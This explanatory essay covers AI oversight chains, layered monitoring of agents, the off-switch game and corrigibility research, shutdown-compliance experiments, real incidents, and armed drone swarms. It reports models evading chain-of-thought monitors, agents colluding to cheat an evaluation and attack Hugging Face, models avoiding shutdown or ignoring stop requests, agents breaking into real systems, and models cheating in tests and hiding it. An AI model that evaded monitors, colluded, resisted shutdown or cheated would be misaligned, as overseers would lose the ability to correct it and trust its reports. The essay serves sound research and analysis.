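A chain works only if every step works. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 90% per step, a chain of five steps succeeds 59% of the time, and a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time. This favours a short chain, but a short chain has to cover the same total gap in fewer steps, so the Guard at each step faces a much stronger opponent.

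Engels and colleagues combined the two effects. In the simplest case, where both sides' lines have a slope of 1:

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

Here D is the total gap in general ability, and A is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini with the same general ability. For example, with a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, the formula gives:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
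|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. Adding more makes each step easier, but no step can succeed more than 91% of the time, because a Guard with a 400-point advantage still loses one game in eleven to a Houdini of equal ability. Beyond four steps, the added risk of failure outweighs the benefit of easier steps.

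If the Guard has no such advantage, the researchers proved that a single step is always best. With a total gap of 400 points, for example, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps less than 6%. At the other extreme, when the game is very hard for Houdinis, the best number of steps grows in proportion to the gap, at about one for every 174 points, or nearly nine for a gap of 1,500 points.

Even the best chain in the example fails two-thirds of the time. A four-step chain would succeed 99% of the time only if each step succeeded 99.75% of the time.

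A company that keeps building stronger systems would also have to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues considered what happens if a single failure means losing control permanently. If each chain fails 10% of the time, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven chains, or after 69 if each fails 1% of the time. At one chain every six months, that would take about three years in the first case and about 34 in the second.

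The experiments tested only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for longer chains. The experiments also measured only whether a Guard could catch or stop a Houdini, but a chain needs each model to be trustworthy enough to guard the next, and failing to cheat in one game doesn't make a model trustworthy. Someone has to repair the models that Guards catch and confirm that the repair worked. The calculation doesn't include the chance that the repair or the check fails.

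### Shared blind spots

The formula also treats the steps as independent. Real overseers may have similar training data and methods, or even be copies of the same model, so they are likely to miss some of the same things.

If three AI reviewers check the same actions and each independently misses 10% of the harmful ones, only one harmful action in a thousand will get past all three. But if 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the reviewers can recognise, each reviewer could still miss 10% overall, while together they would miss just over 5%. That is about fifty times as many as they would miss if their errors were independent, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would hardly help.

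In Backdoor Code, each Guard judged a program five times and the majority decided, which corrects occasional slips. If a model spots a fault 70% of the time and its judgements are independent, a majority of five will spot it 84% of the time. But a model that doesn't understand the trick at all will probably be wrong all five times. Engels and colleagues print one backdoor, written by a version of ChatGPT, that only three Guards identified, although the models came from five companies. They chose it because it was unusually successful, so it doesn't show how often so few Guards catch a backdoor.

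A chain fails if any one step fails, so shared blind spots can make it more reliable by causing the steps to fail on the same occasions. Four independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 66% of the time, but if they always succeed or fail together, they will all succeed 90% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them.

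There are still good reasons to expect the overall effect to be harmful. People estimate *p* by testing overseers on known faults, so the tests omit any fault that neither the testers nor their AI tools can recognise, and the estimate is too high at every step. A capable system might also work out what its overseer misses and do it deliberately, which would make a rare failure frequent. If an untrustworthy system passes one step, it becomes the overseer at the next, where it could deliberately approve a system like itself.

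A company can reduce the overlap by using overseers that work differently, such as the compiler and the existing tests in the Bun port. A model from another developer may also help, though much less if both models learned from similar material. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), lists cascading failures and confusion about authority as typical problems when some agents direct others. When agents work as equals, a typical problem is that they all settle on the same wrong view.

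### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker overseer can also teach a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stood in for human teachers, and the large one for an AI system more capable than they are.

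One might expect the larger model to end up no better than its teacher, but it often did better. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. This required an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's labels. The method recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

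The usual explanation is that the larger model learned much of the task in its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels do little damage because they are hard to imitate, but consistent mistakes are easier to learn. If human teachers always overrate confident answers, a capable student may learn to sound confident, and the method has no obvious way to detect this. A long chain of such teachers could pass the same mistake to every later model.

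Probably the most encouraging later result comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who used a critic to keep a Gemini model from tricking its weaker judge. The critic closed 45% of the gap, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 2023 results, because it measures the gain from adding a critic rather than the student's gain over its teacher. The experiment came closer to the real problem, because the stronger model could earn reward by deceiving its overseer, but it tested only a single step of the chain.

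Evidence from OpenAI's models is more mixed. Many overseers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. It found no sign that they hid complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

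In the terms of the oversight games, Astra seems to be a stronger Houdini, the player that tries to escape oversight, but it tries less often. A company that measures only how often its models misbehave would see an improvement, even though its monitors would be less able to catch the remaining cases.

### Monitoring agents inside OpenAI

AI developers already use AI systems to watch the agents that do their internal work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers followed by a human response:

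1. Activation probes are small programs that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally while it works.
2. A reviewing model examines the agent's behaviour.
3. An investigative agent looks into possible problems.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People decide what to do.

Probes make sense as the first layer because they need little computing power. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compared them with asking a language model whether something was wrong. Asking worked reasonably well when computing power was not a constraint, but probes could do substantially better if they had enough training examples, which new kinds of misbehaviour lack. Probes also use different evidence from that used by a model reviewing text, so the two may be less likely to miss the same problems.

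Adding layers can increase or reduce protection, depending on how they connect. If every layer examines everything and can raise an alarm, each one adds a chance to catch a problem. But if each layer examines only what the previous one passed on, a problem reaches a person only when every layer flags it. With four layers that each pass on 95% of real problems, people would see 81% of them. The second review in Claude Code's approval classifier removed most false alarms but also let more harmful actions through. A company using such a filter should therefore set the early layers to miss as few problems as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.

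Some filtering is unavoidable at this scale. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system, which had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs by March 2026. About 1,000 alerts needed human review, and none was at the highest level of severity. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) adds that the system examined the agents' actions and their written reasoning.

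Reading 20 million runs at one minute each would take about 190 people a full year. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at half an hour each would take one person less than four months. But the absence of alerts at the highest severity could mean either that no agent did anything that serious or that the monitor missed it.

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system from outside the company and found gaps in the version in use through 21 July 2026. OpenAI has since changed the system and now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

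OpenAI also tries to avoid giving its agents an incentive to evade the monitors. If developers rewarded a model whenever its reasoning looked harmless, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. The monitor would then report fewer problems, and people reading its reports might conclude that the training had worked.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* pairs monitoring with alignment tests and sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a model from affecting outside systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that all of the company's methods for measuring alignment have limits. Combining safeguards is sensible, but a sandbox protects people from what a monitor misses only if a model that gets past the monitor can't also get out of the sandbox.

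### What the person at the top still decides

People in such a system no longer check most of the work. They decide what the agents are for, what they may access, which behaviour counts as harmful, and how suspicious something must be before a person sees it. They also decide when to stop. OpenAI paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to reporting by Alex Heath quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

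Setting the agents' goals and limits and deciding when to halt their work are important decisions, and there is a good case for calling them command. The head of a large organisation directs it in roughly the same way, without reading every letter or watching every employee. Foster argues that because agents work out their own course of action as they go, the problem is now to control their pursuit of goals within limited resources and authority, rather than each step. Requiring a person to approve every action would probably produce worse decisions, because people quickly tire of approving things.

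The argument against these chains is that the person at the top knows mostly what the AI supervisors report. If they forward 1,000 cases and wrongly clear 50 others, the person can judge all 1,000 correctly and still miss the 50. The person may also be unable to tell whether a reassuring summary is accurate. Executives have this problem too, but they can usually ask employees with different interests and experience, or go and look. A chain built from one company's models offers fewer independent sources, and a person who looks directly may not understand what they see.

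People can have the authority to stop AI agents without knowing that they need to, as happened for a time at OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board to work together on cheating in an evaluation. Around 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI missed several chances to discover this. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May, but the company did not recognise the wider activity.

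The incident also weakens an assumption behind many chains, that the overseen systems act separately. A monitor that examines one agent at a time could judge each message fairly harmless and miss the plan they form together. An overseer that can communicate with the agents could, in principle, join them in such a plan.

A reasonable test of command is whether the people in charge could discover that the chain had failed without relying on its reports. As with robots and code, random checks would rarely reveal a rare problem, so planting known faults works better. If people secretly insert 200 harmful runs and the chain reports 190, it probably misses between 2% and 9% of faults of that kind. Staff could also report suspicious behaviour directly to someone with the power to stop the agents, without waiting for the monitor to confirm it.

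By this test, people can command agents whose work they understand well enough to plant realistic faults in it and recognise the results. This becomes harder as the agents become more capable than their overseers. The overseers can still plant simple faults, but a chain that catches all of those may miss subtler ones that nobody would have thought to plant.

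## Will an assistant accept correction? The off-switch game

People who discover that their agents have gone wrong still have to stop them, and the agents have to comply. An assistant can have a reason to resist even if it has no ambitions of its own and only serves its user. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to bring someone coffee will fail if anyone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on surviving.

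Russell and his colleagues proposed giving machines a less definite goal. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine has to work out what the person wants from what they say and do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the simplest such game to analyze when a robot would leave its off switch working.

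### Acting, waiting or switching off

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is *u*. It doesn't know *u*, but it has an estimate of how likely each value is. It moves first and has three options:

1. Act at once and bypass the person, which yields *u*.
2. Switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *u*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

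A person who knows *u* and chooses correctly will allow the action if *u* is above zero and stop it otherwise. If E stands for the average over the robot's estimates, then:

value of deferring = E[max(*u*, 0)]

value of not deferring = max(E[*u*], 0)

Deferring is never worse, because the person decides case by case while the robot has to decide on the average.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. There is a 70% chance that the person would be glad of the space, which is worth +10, and a 30% chance that the papers matter, which makes throwing them out worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5 on average. Deferring to the person is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7, because the person stops the robot whenever the papers matter. A robot whose only goal is to help therefore does better by 4.5 if it leaves its off switch alone.

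The gain comes from what the person knows. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would have no reason to wait, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the papers matter.

The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If the chance of +10 rises to 95%, acting is worth 8.75 and deferring 9.5, so the advantage of deferring falls from 4.5 to 0.75. It disappears when the robot is certain. Losing that advantage may be harmless if the robot has learned the person's wishes perfectly, but a robot can also be certain when it is wrong.

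An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making it doubt everything, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, so the trade-off probably gets harder for more capable machines.

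### Mistaken and busy supervisors

Real people make mistakes. If the person in the example chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then:

value of deferring = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 15 × *e* = 7 − 11.5*e*

This falls below the 2.5 from acting at once when *e* is above about 0.39. For the robot that is 95% confident, the threshold is about 0.07. A person who is right nine times out of ten is therefore worth deferring to when the robot is unsure, but not when it is confident.

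Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The worry is that a capable machine could reach the same conclusion about an adult on any subject it understands better than the adult does.

The exact thresholds depend on how people err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

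The paid testers who checked Claude Code's commands erred mostly by allowing dangerous ones, of which they refused only 13.6%. If the person in the example allowed every good action but stopped only 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring to them would be worth about 3.1, only 0.6 more than acting without them.

The original game also assumes that questions cost nothing. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, dropped this assumption, because a person has to take time to listen and think while the robot waits. The error rates and costs in this illustration are invented:

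| Supervisor | Error rate | Cost per question | Value of deferring | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 5% | 0.5 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Busy | 15% | 1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Overloaded | 25% | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The robot is equally unsure in all three rows, but it should stop deferring in the last one. As with robots that call for help, asking is less worthwhile when the operator is overloaded, and here the operator's extra mistakes reduce its value further.

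Acting without asking is less serious than ignoring an order. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot that asks before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. They think it may be better for a robot to ask only when it is really unsure, as long as it still stops when someone tells it to. The off-switch game doesn't distinguish acting without asking from ignoring an order, because the robot bypasses the person in both cases.

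The reasoning that justifies not asking a person can also justify ignoring an order to stop. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that its action is good, the person errs 10% of the time, and the person orders it to stop. The order could be a correct response to a bad action (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045) or a mistaken response to a good one (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). The action still has a 68% chance of being good, and going ahead is worth about +2 on average, so a robot that only maximises the expected payoff would ignore the order. If it had started out 70% confident, it would have obeyed the same order.

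Repeated tasks create another problem. In an example by Freedman and Gleave, a robot has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but does better by staying on and proposing the good one. Giving the person a separate "wait" command solves this, because an order to shut down then implies that nothing else is worth trying.

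### Errors in the robot's own goal

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Their paper *Corrigibility* (2015) set a broader standard than obeying an off switch. A corrigible system should also avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure that any systems it builds are corrigible too.

In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study people to find out. But it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal, so it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A machine's uncertainty protects people only if it covers whatever the programmers got wrong, which here is the goal itself.

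Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this into a series of games. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is an earlier name for assistance games.) Suppose a programming error makes the household robot count the loss of important papers as +15 instead of −15. The robot now assigns a positive value to both outcomes. An order to stop can no longer be evidence to the robot that the action is bad, so it treats the order as the person's mistake.

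In Carey's main game, the robot has a 10% chance of having such an error, and half of the faulty cases lead to a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average result. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can get an average of 0.9 by directing a working robot to a safe action worth 1 and shutting down a faulty one for 0. The protection depends on one small piece of code, which programmers can check much more easily than the robot's whole model of human wishes. The protection fails if the robot can find a way to avoid the situations where the switch works.

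Gleave replied that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that as far as he knew, the researchers behind assistance games had never claimed to solve Carey's version of the problem. Designers can also reduce the risk by having the machine consider many models of the person. These are fair points about assistance games as a way to make machines helpful. But people most need an off switch when other safeguards have failed, so Carey's case for an override that doesn't depend on the machine's model of its user is hard to answer.

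### When the machine knows more

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. An operator with forty robots usually knows less about each robot's surroundings than the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that in such cases, even a perfectly rational person and a machine with the same goal may do better if the machine sometimes acts without asking.

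In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth an average of 1. If it instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because legacy code works well on version 1.0 and does little harm on 2.0.

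If the assistant could also tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer without lowering that average. This is a good argument for machines that explain what they are about to do. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

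### Obedience without doubt

Other designs are meant to make a machine obey even when it is confident. Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, which gives the machine the same payoff if the shutdown button is pressed as it would otherwise have expected. The machine then has nothing to gain by stopping people from pressing the button, but Soares and colleagues found two flaws in the approach.

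If a machine of this kind were writing software for heavy construction equipment, it would not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the equipment obey the button too. It could also have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press is also 10. By its own scoring, the machine then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it gains 5 on average by arranging to shut itself down on tails.

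Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), instead gave the machine five goals in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having little unwanted impact and, last, doing the task. Because the task ranks last, no amount of success at it can outweigh disobedience. Nayebi proved that this produces corrigible behaviour in the version of the game with private information. However, the machine also obeys mistaken orders. If the person decided by tossing a coin, a household robot that always deferred would average 1.25, half of what it could get by acting alone. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection against a faulty goal.

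*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes machines whose final goal is to be off. One that escaped human control would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. Such a machine might threaten people to make them switch it off, though the paper argues that this risk is not so serious.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this can make them much less useful. If a short run would collect one coin and a longer run ten, such an agent would choose between them at random and collect 5.5 coins on average.

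Thorstad also doubts that the problem is bad enough to justify such a sacrifice. A dog may want to eat something it found in the street, but still prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that would rather finish its task may prefer to stop once someone asks, since an urgent request is evidence that continuing would do harm. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because a confident agent can dismiss the request as a mistake. Thorstad replies that an agent would have to be badly confused, or largely indifferent to people, to dismiss an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That seems plausible for clear warnings, but less so for a brief order to stop from a tired operator.

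### Stop requests to current models

Developers train current assistants largely with human ratings and other rewards, not as players in assistance games. This training doesn't guarantee that a model will account for uncertainty about what the user wants, so experiments are needed to find out whether it stops when asked.

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Much of the avoidance may therefore have come from unclear priorities.

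Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models more broadly in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and observed what each model did next. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

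The researchers also ran the second set of tasks without the signature, and planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read as part of their work:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature | Ignored a genuine request, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
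| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests to stop were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. An agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, so reliable obedience is useful only if the agent can tell who has the right to give the order. Signatures greatly reduced failures for most models, including Fable 5, which ignored nearly a quarter of the requests when they were unsigned.

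Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the failures in the recorded developer sessions. They often gave the unfinished task as their reason. In most failures on the other two sets of tasks, the agent issued its next command without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

These tests mostly measured what a model would do next, without carrying out the model's commands. They don't show that any model would resist an operator who cut its power. A hard override like the one Carey recommends would have stopped every one of these models, unless the model had already started something elsewhere.

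### Agents that don't stop to ask

An agent can do serious damage without anyone having told it to stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

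Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python users get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

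The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

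Anthropic calls the two main faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, so in that narrow sense they were serving the people who set the task.

These models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human involvement, so they could only act or stop. Suppose completing an exercise has a value of 10 and breaking into a real company has a value of -1,000. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if there is less than about a 1% chance that the company is real. An assistant that cared about its users' interests would need much stronger evidence than Mythos 5 had before treating the internet as a simulation.

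In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well this large improvement predicts behaviour in real systems. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

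Less dramatic forms of the same problem are common. Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put through its security tests tried to cheat, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran its tests 475 times on each model. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Differences this small could be due to chance, so GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model in the tests, was not clearly less likely to cheat than the other two.

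Afterwards, the models often did not admit to AISI that they had cheated. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide it.

### The words of an order and its purpose

An agent that cheats will often achieve the stated goal while defeating its purpose. If a developer asks for a program that passes its tests, an agent could delete the tests that fail. Soares and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers.

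It would be better for an assistant to do what the person meant, but it can get that wrong too. In the experiment by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 received a stop request with a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and an instruction to cease all activity. It responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". It seems to have taken the warning as a reason to hurry, despite the plain instruction to stop.

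Learning more about the person doesn't always settle what they meant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when the best action for one goal is also a best action for another, a machine that learns by watching may never become certain which goal the person has, even if the person acts perfectly. Gleave gives the example of a machine that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. If the user asks for chocolate, the machine may conclude that they are reluctant to admit what they really like.

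A sensible compromise is for machines to interpret ordinary instructions by their purpose but follow orders to stop literally. A delivery robot told to arrive by six should understand that it may not drive through a flower bed to get there on time. But if the operator tells it to stop, it should stop even if it believes the operator is mistaken, because an unnecessary stop usually delays it by a few minutes, while wrongly refusing to stop may do irreversible damage.

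Even a command to stop sometimes needs interpretation. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine in charge of a building site could endanger people nearby if it let go of all its heavy equipment at once. The people responsible can solve much of this problem by deciding in advance what a safe stop involves for each kind of machine, so that it has a procedure to follow in an emergency.

Serving a person's intent faithfully also doesn't protect anyone that person wants to harm. Only the user's payoff counts in the off-switch game, so a perfect assistant to a burglar would help with the burglary and let the burglar switch it off. Protecting other people requires limits that the user can't remove. For armed machines, this raises the question of whether they should refuse an unlawful order.

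## Armed drone swarms and who commands them

An armed machine can refuse an unlawful order only if it can recognise what the order will lead to. Some armed drones now get orders that leave much of the outcome open, because the operator chooses an area and a kind of target, and the drones work out the route, the timing and which of them will strike.

### Drones per operator

Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, runs the first drone swarms known to be used routinely in combat. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes a unit that had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched as many as eight, and the company had tested swarms of 25. In a common operation, one drone scouts a Russian trench and the others bomb it. The bombing drones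 are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along the trench, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025).

A mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and a drone operator), where the unit would otherwise need nine. With three drones, that is still one person per drone, instead of three. Even with eight drones, there are fewer than three drones per person.

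Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that another Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. Targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Software plans the routes, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. If a bomber flies unattended for 50 minutes and needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out formula gives 13 bombers per pilot. But if five arrive together, the last must wait 16 minutes near its target, where the enemy may shoot it down. Automation can also create work. An officer in a different Ukrainian brigade warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

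Most cheap drones still have their own operator, according to RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 commentary by Richard Drake. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that the drones Russia launches by the hundred generally follow assigned routes and don't divide targets among themselves, so they form a salvo rather than a swarm. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has yet used autonomous swarms on a large scale.

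Swarmer's own claims go much further. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, has said one swarm can include up to 690 drones. The company also says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure of 690 probably describes what the design allows, because Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing groups of ten or more small drones for operational use. The mission total doesn't show how many missions involved several drones. Swarmer raised about $15 million on the stock market in March 2026, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise large numbers.

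American forces have published no comparable combat figures. In January 2026, each US drone still needed at least one trained operator directing it constantly for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That month, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a whole fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said he wanted that person always to understand what the system was doing and why.

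The Pentagon said in November that the programme allows one operator to direct a mixed fleet of drones, but did not say how many. The department will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Grosvenor and colleagues report that their GURU software coordinates teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision, but only in simulation.

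The Pentagon is still planning the organisation that would use such fleets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo two months later set deadlines for working out the details, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Which decisions stay with a person

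In the trench attacks, the operator sets the zone and gives the command to engage. The drones decide which of them will drop bombs and when. Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. That could mean that someone looks at the trench and approves the attack, or that someone orders the drones in advance to attack any enemy position they find. The difference matters more than the number of drones, but the published description fits either reading.

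Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the stricter version, in which an operator examines what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision. They develop such systems, and their scene is an illustration, not a record of a mission. Kupriienko has described a looser arrangement. He said a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible", so the designers have to prepare the software for failures in advance. An operator who approves a target and then can't intervene has some command but very little oversight.

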